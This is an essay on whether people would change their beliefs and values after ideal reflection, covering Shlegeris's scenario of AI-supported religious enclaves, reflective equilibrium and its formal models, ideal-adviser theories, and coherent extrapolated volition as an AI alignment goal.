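# Would people change their minds after ideal reflection, and what follows if they would not?

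## The question and where it comes from

Ideal reflection means thinking a matter through with all the relevant information, enough time and ability, and no manipulation. Although no one has ever done this, philosophers use the idea to test beliefs and values. They ask what a person would believe or want after such reflection, and many give that answer more weight than what the person believes or wants today. Researchers in artificial intelligence are interested in the test because a system built to serve human values has to serve some version of them, and a person's present values may differ from the values they would hold after long, well-informed thought.

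Some people expect ideal reflection to clear away most mistaken beliefs and values. In one version of this hope, anyone with full wisdom and a trustworthy, emotionally perceptive AI assistant would eventually give them up. Others expect many people to refuse to reflect in this way, or to finish with the views they had at the start. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, took the pessimistic side in a 2025 essay, "Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000", which illustrates the dispute with a concrete scenario.

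### The pastor's question

Shlegeris begins by assuming that the more familiar dangers of AI are avoided. AI systems do not seize power, and they do broadly what people ask. Power stays spread among people roughly as it is now. Taxes on AI companies fund something like a universal basic income, so people can live without working and can afford AI help. No central authority decides how much an AI may help someone keep beliefs that wider contact or further thought would change. Something like current norms carries over, including America's tolerance of homeschooling, which is greater than that of many other rich countries.

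The scenario depends heavily on that last assumption. A government, or the companies that write the rules for their models, could prevent the scenario by requiring assistants to confront their users with opposing views. But such a requirement would itself impose an official view of how people ought to think, and Shlegeris wants to know what happens without one.

In this future the outside world becomes more frightening. Online platforms already compete to hold attention, and Shlegeris, who spent many unsupervised hours online as a teenager and was glad of them, would worry about a teenager doing the same now. AI would speed this up by letting movements try out provocative positions as fast as machines can produce media. Small communities could make films and books good enough to keep their members' whole attention, whereas today a shortage of talented writers and producers keeps most people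 partly in the mainstream. Manipulators could also target more people. At present, only the very rich are worth months of a skilled person's study, but that limit disappears once AI labour costs almost nothing. A stranger who flirts with you may then be following a plan that took an AI the equivalent of years to draw up.

Shutting all this out also becomes easier. Parents who want to do so today must vet books and websites, find another curriculum for every subject and live near enough families who agree with them. Their children often lack the credentials and contacts they later need for a career, but that stops mattering when nobody needs a career. An AI could write ten thousand novels that fit the family's values and are as gripping as secular ones, teach advanced calculus without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. Shlegeris also considers what happens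 if people stop dying of old age. The elders who set a church's rules in 2025 could still be in charge in 3025, instead of being replaced by younger people.

Shlegeris puts a pastor in this world who asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. The AI says that the members will become more faithful over time if they deliberately use AI to defend their faith, and will lose their faith otherwise. The pastor asks for advice and gets detailed recommendations on content filters, monitoring, and lessons that prepare young people to resist doubt. Some of the congregation follow the advice and keep their faith for a very long time.

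An aligned assistant is a system that reliably serves its user's interests or values. The pastor's AI is aligned in one sense, because it serves the values he has now. People disagree about whether it should serve the values he would have after ideal reflection, and the disagreement concerns many people besides creationists. *The religion problem in AI alignment*, an essay on what it means to fit AI to human values, centres on the fact that most people alive today are religious. An assistant that adopts its users' current values will therefore adopt religious values for most of them.

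### The hopeful reply

Shlegeris reports that many of his acquaintances are more optimistic. They argue that people would not choose such an enclave in reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's particular judgments, general principles and background beliefs fit together after mutual adjustment. If the homeschoolers really weighed the arguments and evidence, they would see that a young Earth does not fit the geology. Fundamentalists would work through their doubts and end up with a subtler faith or none. The strong form of this claim is that everyone would converge on something like secular liberalism. A much weaker form is that everyone would become open to changing their minds, which a person can do while staying devout.

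Shlegeris does not believe that most people work this way. He argues that if a superintelligent AI tells a devout Christian that the faith is unfounded, the Christian will stop using that AI, perhaps switching to an equally good one that is more agreeable. If religious parents are told that their children will reflect better after meeting a range of views, they will question that idea of success and carry on as before. He suspects the optimists of the typical mind fallacy, which is assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. His friends have organized their lives around following arguments, and they imagine that everyone would do so given the chance.

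That is a fair criticism of anyone whose optimism rests on their own circle of friends, but it doesn't show that the optimism is wrong. Shlegeris cites no survey or experiment on how devout people respond to reflection, and he says he is not confident events would go this way. Many believers would also reject the claim that they put loyalty before truth. They would say they hold their faith because it is true, which grants that its truth matters.

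Shlegeris gives two reasons to care about the answer. First, he thinks it plausible that voting rights would go only to people alive when advanced AI arrived, since otherwise power would go to whoever produced the most descendants. Closed communities could then permanently remain an important voting bloc. Second, even if these communities had no influence, he would find their persistence sad, because he had once hoped for a future in which people were basically reasonable.

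### Four questions

The argument between Shlegeris and the optimists runs together several matters that need separate answers:

1. Would people revise their views if they did reflect ideally?
2. If a view survived ideal reflection, would its survival show that the view is right?
3. If people would keep their views, should others leave them alone?
4. Will the reflection ever take place?

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Even if nearly everyone would revise their views after ideal reflection, the pastor's congregation might never do that reflection, and a thousand years later its members would be living by views they would have dropped. A view that someone would keep after any amount of thought might still be false, if they started from premises that no argument could make them give up. And someone can think a neighbour is plainly wrong, and would still be wrong after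 any amount of reflection, yet believe it isn't their place to interfere.

Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides are addressing different questions. The optimists make a claim about what people would conclude if they thought carefully, while most of Shlegeris's reply concerns whether they will start. Both could be correct, since the homeschoolers might change their minds after ideal reflection and still go to great lengths to avoid it. Some of those who replied to Shlegeris also dispute the prediction that people will avoid reflection, arguing that few could keep away from honest assistants forever.

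### Refusing to reflect, and reflecting without revising

Whether a person reflects is independent of whether reflection would change their mind, so there are four cases. The examples in the table all concern the view that children should grow up inside the congregation with as little outside contact as possible.

| | Ideal reflection would change the view | Ideal reflection would not change the view |
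|---|---|---|
| **Reflects** | A mother studies how children fare inside and outside the community, listens to people who left, and sends her own to an outside school. | A father goes through the same material with the same care, disputes none of the facts, and keeps his children at home because shared worship matters most to him. |
| **Refuses to reflect** | A pastor installs the filters before hearing any objection. Had he heard the objections, he would have taken the filters down. | An elder turns down the same invitation. Had she accepted, she would have come out with the view she took in. |

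Three of these four households look alike to a visitor, with the children at home and the filters on. But the father has heard the case against his view and can say why it failed to move him, while the pastor and the elder have heard nothing. No one can tell the pastor and the elder apart by watching them, and they may not be able to tell either. We have grounds for saying that the father will never change his mind, but saying so of the pastor is a guess. The argument that people should be left alone if their views would survive ideal reflection covers only the right-hand column, and refusing to change one's mind is not enough to belong there.

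Some people who refuse ideal reflection think they know where it would lead. Shlegeris expects the strongest resistance from those who can easily see that reflection would change them in ways they now find horrifying. The pastor in his example seems to be one of them, since the AI has told him that his congregation will lose its religion if it is left unprotected. But that forecast is about ordinary contact with a world full of addictive media and personalized persuasion, whereas ideal reflection excludes manipulation by definition. A faith that would not survive ten years in such a world might or might not survive an honest, unhurried examination. The pastor has therefore learned that his congregation is vulnerable, but not what its members would think after reflecting well.

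Ryan Greenblatt makes the same distinction when he estimates how much of the future's possible value people might waste, in a conversation with Shlegeris on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He attributes a lot of the loss to people who hardly try to reflect on what to do with the resources they control, and some of it to people who would still disagree after their reasoning and decision-making had improved a great deal. Greenblatt calls these things very hard to predict and adds that trade between people with different aims could reduce the loss, so the figures behind "a lot" and "some" are guesses. The two losses would need different remedies. Better tools for thinking, or stronger reasons to use them, might reduce the loss from carelessness, but they would do little about disagreements that remain after people have used them.

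### Beliefs, values and rules for forming them

Shlegeris explains the refusals by distinguishing object-level beliefs from meta-level principles. An object-level belief is about the world or about what is right, such as "the Earth is less than ten thousand years old" or "children should obey their parents". A meta-level principle is about how to form beliefs, such as "believe what you would believe if you were better informed". A person can usually hold both without noticing any conflict, until a trusted source reports that a better-informed version of them would drop the belief. They then have to give up either the belief or the principle, and Shlegeris predicts that most people will keep the belief if it is central to their identity.

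It can be reasonable to keep a belief that an AI assistant contradicts. Suppose a woman is 99.9 per cent sure of something, and her assistant, which answers questions of that kind correctly 95 per cent of the time, tells her she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds that she is wrong rise from 1:999 to 19:999. She should still be about 98 per cent sure, and should suspect the assistant's answer before her own. But if three equally reliable assistants independently told her she was wrong, she should be only about 13 per cent sure. (Real AI models learn from much the same data, so their agreement would count for less than this.) The Christian in Shlegeris's example instead looks for an assistant that gives the preferred answer, and someone who chooses sources that way will not be moved by any number of contrary reports.

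Religious people also have principles about how to form beliefs. A believer may hold that revelation outranks observation, or that a tradition many generations old deserves more trust than one clever argument. Advising this person to believe what they would believe if better informed gives little guidance until someone specifies what counts as being informed. The same problem affects an appealing compromise in which an AI would teach people to reason well and leave the conclusions to them. The compromise works only if there is an account of good reasoning that does not already favor either the believer or the geologist.

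The distinction between factual beliefs and values applies at both levels. The age of the Earth does not depend on what anyone thinks, and the evidence for it is the same for everybody. If someone had all of that evidence, understood it and still believed in a young Earth, we would naturally suspect that their reflection had gone wrong. It is much less clear whether to suspect this when someone fully understands two ways of life and prefers the more obedient one. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact for that person to be wrong about.

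Many values depend on factual beliefs, so information can change them. A medieval Christian who hated Jews because he believed they had killed Christ might have given up the hatred if he had stopped believing the claim. He might also have given it up after living through a pogrom as one of its victims, an experience that would have given him no new premise. Or he might have stopped believing the claim but kept the hatred and found another reason for it. How much of a person's morality would survive the loss of the false beliefs it depends on has to be worked out value by value.

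The optimists Shlegeris describes move quickly from the idea that homeschoolers would learn some geology to the idea that everyone would become a secular liberal. The first change is easier, since many devout Christians, including some who homeschool their children, already accept that the Earth is billions of years old.

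## Reflective equilibrium: what it means for a belief to survive reflection

Shlegeris's optimistic acquaintances take the term reflective equilibrium from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it in a method for testing moral views. When someone's judgment clashes with a principle they hold, they change whichever seems weaker. A belief survives reflection if the person still holds it once no clashes remain. How much its survival proves depends on what the person had to consider.

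### From logic to ethics

Nelson Goodman first proposed the idea in 1955, before it was called reflective equilibrium, to explain what justifies rules of inference (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). He argued that we justify an inference by showing that it follows a rule we accept, and a rule by showing that it yields inferences we accept. When the two clash, we amend the rule if we cannot accept an inference it yields, and reject the inference if we are unwilling to amend the rule. A gambler at roulette who feels that red is due after ten blacks should give up the hunch, because keeping it would mean giving up rules of probability that he relies on everywhere else.

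Rawls set out a method for ethics in a 1951 paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He began with the judgments of people he called competent judges. They need only normal intelligence, but must know ordinary facts about the world, be willing to reconsider, allow for their own prejudices and be able to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Rawls did not select judges by what they believe, because it would be circular to support principles with the verdicts of people chosen for accepting those principles. He kept only judgments that concerned real conflicts, followed a careful inquiry, felt certain, and came from someone with nothing to gain or fear from the verdict. Competent judges also had to broadly agree on them and reach them without consciously applying a principle. The next task was to find principles that would reproduce these judgments case by case.

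By the time Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, his tests for judgments were looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium* summarizes them as requiring that the person judging have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. Judgments that pass are called considered judgments. Each person now works from their own considered judgments, so the method may or may not lead people to agree.

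### One question, four rounds

Suppose a mother in the pastor's congregation wonders whether she should be reading her fifteen-year-old daughter's messages. She starts with four judgments: her husband may not read her letters, an employer may not read an employee's private messages, a neighbour may not read her daughter's messages, and she may read her daughter's messages herself.

In the first round she tries a simple principle, that nobody may read another person's private messages without permission. It fits three of her judgments and conflicts with the fourth.

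She is sure of the fourth, so in the second round she changes the principle. Everything fits the new one, which is that nobody may read an adult's messages without permission and only parents may read their child's messages.

In the third round she tries the new rules on a case she had not considered. At seventeen she wrote letters to the man she later married, and she is certain that her father had no right to open them. So she limits the rule about children to those too young to cope with what a stranger might send them.

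That makes the answer depend on a fact about her daughter. In the fourth round she admits that the girl has already dealt sensibly with several unpleasant strangers, and gives up the judgment she was sure of in the second round. Three of her four starting judgments have survived.

If she had stopped after the second round, with rules trimmed to fit what she already thought, she would have been in narrow reflective equilibrium. Rawls was more interested in the wide kind, in which a person considers every principle that might plausibly fit their judgments, along with the arguments for and against each. He doubted that anyone could finish this process. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979), Norman Daniels objected to the common view that a moral theory consists of judgments plus principles. He argued that this view leaves no way to justify either unless the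 judgments are given some special authority. Daniels added a third set of beliefs, the background theories, which might include a psychology of adolescence or an account of what parental authority is for.

Background theories can restore a belief as well as remove it. If the mother believes that God will hold her answerable for her daughter's soul until the girl leaves home, that gives her a reason to return to the judgment she dropped. But under Daniels's independence constraint, a background theory supports a principle only if it rests partly on something other than the judgments the principle was meant to explain. If the mother's only reason for believing this about God is her certainty that she may read the messages, the belief gives that judgment no additional support.

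In wide equilibrium, any starting judgment can be revised, even one that Rawls calls a fixed point. A person may end up with a completely different outlook, like someone converted by reading Marx or Nietzsche.

### A formal model

"Fit together" is vague, and critics have wondered whether the method amounts to more than a metaphor. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered them with a model that a computer can run. It contains a fixed list of sentences with logical links between them. A simulated person has commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles drawn from the same list. Three measures rate the combination. Each equals 1 − *x*², where *x* is a kind of misfit:

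- **Account** is how well the theory matches the commitments. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1, and a sentence that the theory implies but the person has no view on costs 0.3. Dividing the total by the number of sentences (counting a sentence and its negation as one) gives *x*.
- **Systematicity** is how much the theory gets out of few principles. Here *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, so a theory with a single principle gets full marks.
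- **Faithfulness** is how much of the starting point remains. Each initial commitment that the person has dropped or reversed costs 1, new commitments cost nothing, and dividing by the number of sentences again gives *x*.

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

*Z* = α<sub>A</sub> × account + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness

The program picks the theory that scores best given the current commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always stops. They call the result a full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else.

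The mother's first two rounds fit into this model with seven sentences: her four cases, the strict rule against reading anyone's messages, the rule about adults and the rule about children. She can end with the strict rule and stop reading her daughter's messages, which reverses one of her starting judgments, or end with the two separate rules and keep reading them. The first option lowers faithfulness and the second lowers systematicity by the same small amount, to 1 − (1/7)², or about 0.980.

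| End state | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, stops reading | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | **0.998** | 0.986 |
| Two rules, carries on | 1 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.986 | **0.998** |

The weights are listed in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. The program starts from the mother's four judgments and reaches the higher-scoring state in each column. She has the same evidence in both columns and makes no logical mistake in either. She changes her mind if she cares more about having a simple theory, but not if she cares more about staying close to her initial judgments.

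With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use in their examples (0.35, 0.55 and 0.10), the strict rule still scores higher, at 0.998 against 0.989, but the program ends with the two rules. Its first step compares theories with the judgments she has not yet revised, and the strict rule fits those badly. Once it has chosen the two rules, changing only the theory or only the commitments lowers the score. So someone can take every step correctly and still stop at a position that doesn't have the highest score. This seems to be uncommon in simple cases. When Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random starting points, 95 per cent of the stopping points had the highest possible score, and the figure was 88 per cent when they varied the weights instead.

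They leave open who should set the weights. The right weights might be part of the method, vary with the topic, or be up to the person reflecting. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar problem for idealized reflection in general, since there are many possible procedures and someone has to choose among them.

### Do different starting points come together?

Rawls allowed that the end point might depend on a person's initial judgments and the course their reflection took, but he did not try to settle how often that happens. Andreas Freivogel, a philosopher at the University of Bern, used the formal model to investigate this. He generated 13,000 random networks of seven sentences and gave each to two simulated reasoners with different starting commitments. In 2,444 of these pairs, each reasoner could reach exactly one full equilibrium. Both reasoners had the same equilibrium in 648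 of those 2,444 pairs, or about 27 per cent.

Partial agreement was more common. Only 7 per cent of pairs began with commitments that could all be true together, while 31 per cent of the paired end states were compatible. Some of that increase has little to do with the reasoners moving closer to each other. A set of commitments that contradicts itself is compatible with nothing, so a reasoner can raise the figure just by removing their own contradictions. Freivogel also compared the two reasoners' commitments sentence by sentence and found that their similarity typically increased only slightly.

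Freivogel also took 30 networks and started a reasoner from every possible set of commitments. In the typical network, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones. Reflection therefore ruled out most positions. Yet in all 30 networks, for every sentence on the list, some reasoner ended up accepting it and another ended up denying it.

These reasoners never talked to each other, and their sentences had no content that they could check against evidence. Conversation and evidence would probably help real people to agree. Still, a second model gives a less encouraging result. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) guaranteed that each member of a simulated community would reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to settle on a small number of them. Anyone who expects everyone to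 converge therefore needs a further reason, such as common evidence or the effect of conversation, and how far conversation changes real people's minds is a question for experiments.

### The weight of first convictions

The oldest complaint about the method is that it gives too much weight to people's initial convictions. Richard Brandt pointed out in 1979 that nobody had offered a reason to think that people's more strongly held initial moral beliefs are more credible. If they are not, a person who makes those beliefs coherent may only be producing a consistent fiction. R. M. Hare suspected that many of these convictions were prejudices. The mother in the example grew up among parents who read everything their children wrote, and that may be the only reason she felt so sure.

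Peter Singer supported the complaint with an evolutionary argument. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer thinks this is because our ancestors evolved strong feelings about killing at close quarters, whereas killing someone by means of a railway switch has been possible for only a century or two. He thinks that difference has no moral significance. If he is right, a theory designed to respect both reactions partly reflects what our ancestors happened to encounter.

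Defenders reply that this objection applies to narrow equilibrium. In wide equilibrium, Singer's account of evolution is one of the background theories, and anyone it persuades can trust the footbridge reaction less. The formal model partly supports the defenders. Beisbart and colleagues observe that the method's conservatism depends on the weight given to faithfulness, so Brandt's charge cannot be true or false of the method in general.

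The reply works, but Singer noticed that if the method can absorb any criticism of our intuitions, including his own, it comes close to advising people to consider all the arguments and make up their minds. T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's main defenders, concedes that this is largely correct. He answers that the method still forbids anyone to declare a class of judgments justified, or to throw one out, before reflection starts. That is a real restriction, and a believer who places revelation beyond revision rejects it.

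### The coherent fanatic

In a 2010 paper, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath describe a harder case, in which someone is convinced, after calm thought, that morality requires killing people at random. He is well informed, has nothing to gain and follows the method correctly, and he still believes it. Few of us would call his belief reasonable. Kelly and McGrath therefore argue that reaching equilibrium is not enough to make a belief reasonable, and that the judgments a person starts from must be reasonable too.

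This can happen easily in the formal model. Suppose a person's initial commitments are exactly the consequences of one principle. Account, systematicity and faithfulness then all equal 1, so no change can improve the person's position, however the three are weighted. This is true of almost any consistent principle.

One reply is to make the reflection wider, so that the fanatic has to consider the victims, rival principles and whether he would accept being chosen himself. He then has to fit many more judgments into his theory, and some will probably conflict with it. Rawls would discard judgments a person holds with little confidence, but Carl Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), argues for including them and giving them whatever weight they merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone on the far right who is faintly drawn to equality. If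 he has to set that feeling aside at the start because it is faint, he loses what might have been his best reason to change. Knight seems right about this, but his point doesn't resolve Kelly and McGrath's case, since they can suppose that their fanatic has no such feelings.

Another reply is to restrict the starting judgments. A modest rule would exclude contradictions and factual errors, and a stricter one would exclude every belief the person has no justification for holding. The stricter rule would exclude the fanatic's beliefs, but we can apply it only if we already know which moral beliefs are justified, and that prior knowledge, rather than reflection, would then mostly determine which beliefs survive. Sem de Maagt's *Reflective equilibrium and moral objectivity* (2017) describes this as a standing dilemma for the method. Critics say that it either leads to relativism or is a disguised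 form of intuitionism, meaning that it tacitly relies on some moral judgments being trustworthy in themselves.

Scanlon argues instead that we can accept that someone is well informed and has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting that they are justified. We can go back to the point where their reflection diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision there. This is the most convincing of the replies, but accepting it means giving up the idea that surviving reflection is enough to vindicate a belief.

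### The creationist's equilibrium

A creationist might believe that Genesis is literal history, that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old, that geologists say otherwise because they have assumed God played no part, and that a society that stops believing Genesis loses its morals. Each belief lends some support to the others, and if he looks no further, he is already in narrow equilibrium.

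Wide reflection would expose him to the evidence and to rival explanations of it. Daniels devised the independence constraint for moral principles, but the same reasoning makes the third belief harder to defend. If the creationist distrusts geologists only because they contradict Genesis, his distrust adds nothing to the case for Genesis. He would need some other ground, such as finding them unreliable on questions that Genesis doesn't address. That will be hard to find, because geologists date rocks using the same physics that nuclear power stations depend on, and he trusts those stations to supply his electricity.

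His faith may be more likely to survive reflection. Perhaps he believes in God because of prayers he thinks were answered, or because he has seen people he loves give up drinking. Those reasons don't depend on the age of the Earth, so the easiest adjustment is to keep his faith and stop reading Genesis as a historical record. His views on raising children would then lose one support but might keep several others.

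But the method doesn't force him to make that adjustment. In 1857 the naturalist Philip Gosse suggested that God had made the world recently, complete with traces of a past that never happened. No observation can contradict this. But to predict what a drill will bring up, a follower of Gosse must use the geologists' whole account and then add that most of it never took place. His theory therefore needs at least one more principle than theirs. In the formal model this makes it less systematic, and the loss can be as small as the mother's when she kept two rules instead of one. If he puts enough weight on staying faithful to his starting point, he will accept the loss, and his belief in a young Earth will survive reflection.

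The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such people to a scientist with a "cast iron" commitment to creationism, who may follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable findings. "Cast iron" could describe two different scientists. The first would keep believing in a young Earth whatever he learned, so he has not put that belief through wide reflection, which leaves every belief open to revision. The second tested the belief against everything else he believes and kept it because of the weight he gave it. We can fairly ask him to defend that weight. He can't defend it by pointing out that his beliefs now fit together, because a different weight would have given him a different set that fits just as well.

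## What a person would want if better informed

The creationist who still believes in a young Earth because he stays close to his initial beliefs has broken no rule of reflective equilibrium. Many philosophers have tried another test, in which they imagine improving the person rather than rearranging the beliefs. They ask what someone would want if they knew more, reasoned better or could picture the options more vividly. Those wants are the person's extrapolated preferences. People use a simple form of this test when they say "you wouldn't want that if you knew what was in it".

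### From observer to adviser

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the nonmoral facts and can picture them all at once. Firth left out moral facts because including them would make the definition circular. The observer is also consistent, has no personal stake or special attachments, and is otherwise a normal human being. This is a demanding test, because if two ideal observers disagreed about whether the mother in the pastor's congregation may read her daughter's messages, reading them would be neither right nor wrong.

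Richard Brandt's 1979 test uses the person's own desires instead of an impartial stranger's. He defined the good as what it is rational to desire, and counted a desire as rational if it would survive a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that the person, without a therapist, repeatedly and vividly goes over the relevant science of their day, publicly available facts and the principles of logic, and nobody tells them what to value. Brandt expected this to weaken desires that rest on false beliefs or childhood deprivation, such as the urge to hoard tins in a man who once went hungry but now has plenty. But it could also spoil desires that seem healthy. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who vividly pictured what goes on inside people's bodies might no longer enjoy eating in company.

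Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk but doesn't realize he is dehydrated. Milk would make him feel worse, while water or clear soda would help. These facts hold whatever he believes or wants, as *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) points out, and he could learn them by trial and error. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who has full and vivid information about the first and reasons without mistakes. What is good for Lonnie is what this second Lonnie would want him to want.

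What the second Lonnie wants for himself would suit a different situation, even though it would be simpler to ask about. Someone with full information has no use for a guidebook, but a lost traveller may need one. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a labourer with little schooling whose informed self has learned to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self's desire to work on hard problems has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. Michael Smith made a similar point with Gary Watson's story of a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly calm version of the player would walk over and shake hands. The real player might lash out if he got that close, so his calm self would advise him to leave. Philosophers call theories like Railton's ideal adviser theories because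 they rely on what the informed self would advise, not on what he wants for himself.

An adviser needs some standard for turning his own preferences into advice. Shemmer compares him to a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, which might benefit the man but not the neighbour. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote someone's good, which the theory was supposed to define.

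Shemmer also considers a man whose informed self converts to a religion, which the information permits but doesn't require. The convert wants his actual self to follow, but the actual man sees no reason to. Shemmer answers that an adviser should give only advice he could justify to someone the actual man has good reason to trust. By the same standard, if the pastor's informed self lost his faith when the evidence permitted but didn't require it, that alone wouldn't show that the pastor should give up his own. Shemmer thinks this is the most coherent version of Railton's theory, but argues that it still conflicts with ordinary ideas of well-being.

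David Lewis and Michael Smith both considered whether different people would agree under ideal conditions. Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would value it under ideal conditions, where valuing a thing means wanting to want it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that Lewis's conditions require perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Lewis left open how many people "we" would include, since people might differ even after imagining everything accurately. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith held that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. On his account, a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates well, which includes making their desires fit together. He added that there are reasons of the kind we take ourselves to have only if all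 fully rational people would agree about what to do in a given situation.

These theories lead to different questions about whether the pastor should install his content filters:

| Account | Question about the filters |
|---|---|
| Firth | Would every impartial observer who knew all the non-moral facts approve of his installing them? |
| Brandt | Would he still want them after repeatedly and vividly going over the evidence about children who grow up with and without them? |
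| Railton | Would a fully informed version of him want the actual pastor to want them? |
| Lewis | Would we want to want them if we had imagined both kinds of childhood as fully as possible? |
| Smith | Would everyone, if fully rational, want a person in his position to install them? |

A pastor who knew every fact and still put his congregation's faith first could pass Brandt's and Railton's tests. Firth's observer, who has no congregation, might disapprove. Under Smith's test, one fully rational person who did not share the pastor's priorities could be enough to show that the pastor had no reason to put his congregation's faith first.

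### Correcting a fact or changing a value

Joe Carlsmith uses the term "idealizing subjectivism" for views on which something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain favourable attitudes towards it after going through an idealization procedure. The procedure is whatever process the view specifies for turning the person's actual attitudes into improved ones. "Relative to a person" means that the value gives that person reasons to act, though it may give none to anyone else.

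An idealizing subjectivist thinks that friendship is valuable for people because they would want it if they were well informed. A similar-sounding view reverses the explanation, so that well-informed people all want friendship because they have noticed that it is valuable anyway. If that were so, their attitudes would detect value as a thermometer detects heat, and idealizing subjectivism would be false.

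Part of the appeal is that people can be wrong about what is good for them even if no values exist apart from anyone's attitudes. But Carlsmith's cases involve different kinds of mistake. In one, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a simple robot with no feelings. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it. He would still care just as much about creatures with feelings, but would have learned that the robot isn't one of them.

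Betty is passionate about a cause, but would drop it if she realized that her passion came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. She would have learned something about herself, and the cause would be no better or worse than before. She would change her mind because she doesn't want to hold convictions for that sort of reason. Another woman might learn the same thing about herself, feel grateful to her friend and keep supporting the cause.

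Denny is about to buy a grand piano for $10,000. He already knows that giving the money to an anti-malaria charity instead would probably save several lives. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. We might say that he would then grasp the facts better, or only that the picture would put pressure on his feelings. He could also vividly picture himself playing the piano, and it isn't obvious how much time he should spend on each picture in ideal reflection.

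Giovanni has three inconsistent beliefs, and learning more about suits or children wouldn't tell him which one to drop. He thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. If he had to give up one of these beliefs, he would decide that there is a difference after all, and he could go on buying suits. Someone else who started with the same three beliefs might drop a different one and begin giving to charity.

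Some parents want obedient children only because they believe disobedient ones grow up miserable. These parents are like Alfred. Parents who value obedience for its own sake, but also want their children to think for themselves, are closer to Giovanni. Reflection may make them choose between the two, and optimists need a further argument that they would choose independence.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

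Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this kind of thinking to everyone at once in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was considering what goal to give a superintelligent AI. Programmers who wrote in their own moral code would risk making its errors permanent. If Athenians in Plato's time had done this, their AI might still be protecting slavery. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. He described the conditions in four clauses:

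- We "knew more". Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. Anyone who knows that it is in box B would serve him better by giving him box B.
- We "thought faster". People could then follow arguments that they now have no time to finish.
- We "were more the people we wished we were". If a man hates his own jealousy, the AI would give less weight to what he wants out of jealousy.
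- We "had grown up farther together". People change through each other's company, so the AI would predict how they would develop with one another, not how each would develop alone.

The AI would act where the resulting wishes converged and supported each other. It would also extrapolate and interpret people's wishes in the way they would want. This risks circularity, because their wishes about the procedure are among the things that need improving.

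The AI would judge coherence by how many people shared a wish, how strongly they held it, and how strongly others opposed it, not by majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to account for three sources of doubt: uncertainty about what a person would come to want ("spread"), conflict among one person's wishes ("muddle"), and the difficulty of explaining the improved person's wish to the person as they are now ("distance"). He set a higher standard for imposing a positive plan than for stopping people from doing something they would predictably regret.

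This makes the proposal less ambitious than it first sounds. On Smith's view, people have reasons only if all fully rational people would agree, but Yudkowsky's AI could act on partial agreement and hold back where there was too little. Suppose devout and secular families still disagreed about how to raise children after this improvement. The AI might prevent a catastrophe that nearly all of them would regret, but it would have no coherent wish about child-rearing to carry out.

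Yudkowsky soon considered the 2004 essay out of date. In later writing, he still treated coherent extrapolated volition as a reasonable goal for developers who were extremely confident that they could give an AI any goal they chose, but he did not recommend it for the first advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he called it unworkable on a first try because human values are too complex to get exactly right. This engineering objection would apply even if everyone would want the same things when better informed.

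### Knowing what every life is like

Railton's adviser has to take in all the relevant facts and then compare the options. Several philosophers have doubted that anyone could do both. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. Much of what matters about a life is what it is like to live it, and a description may not convey that, so the adviser may have to live every life open to the person.

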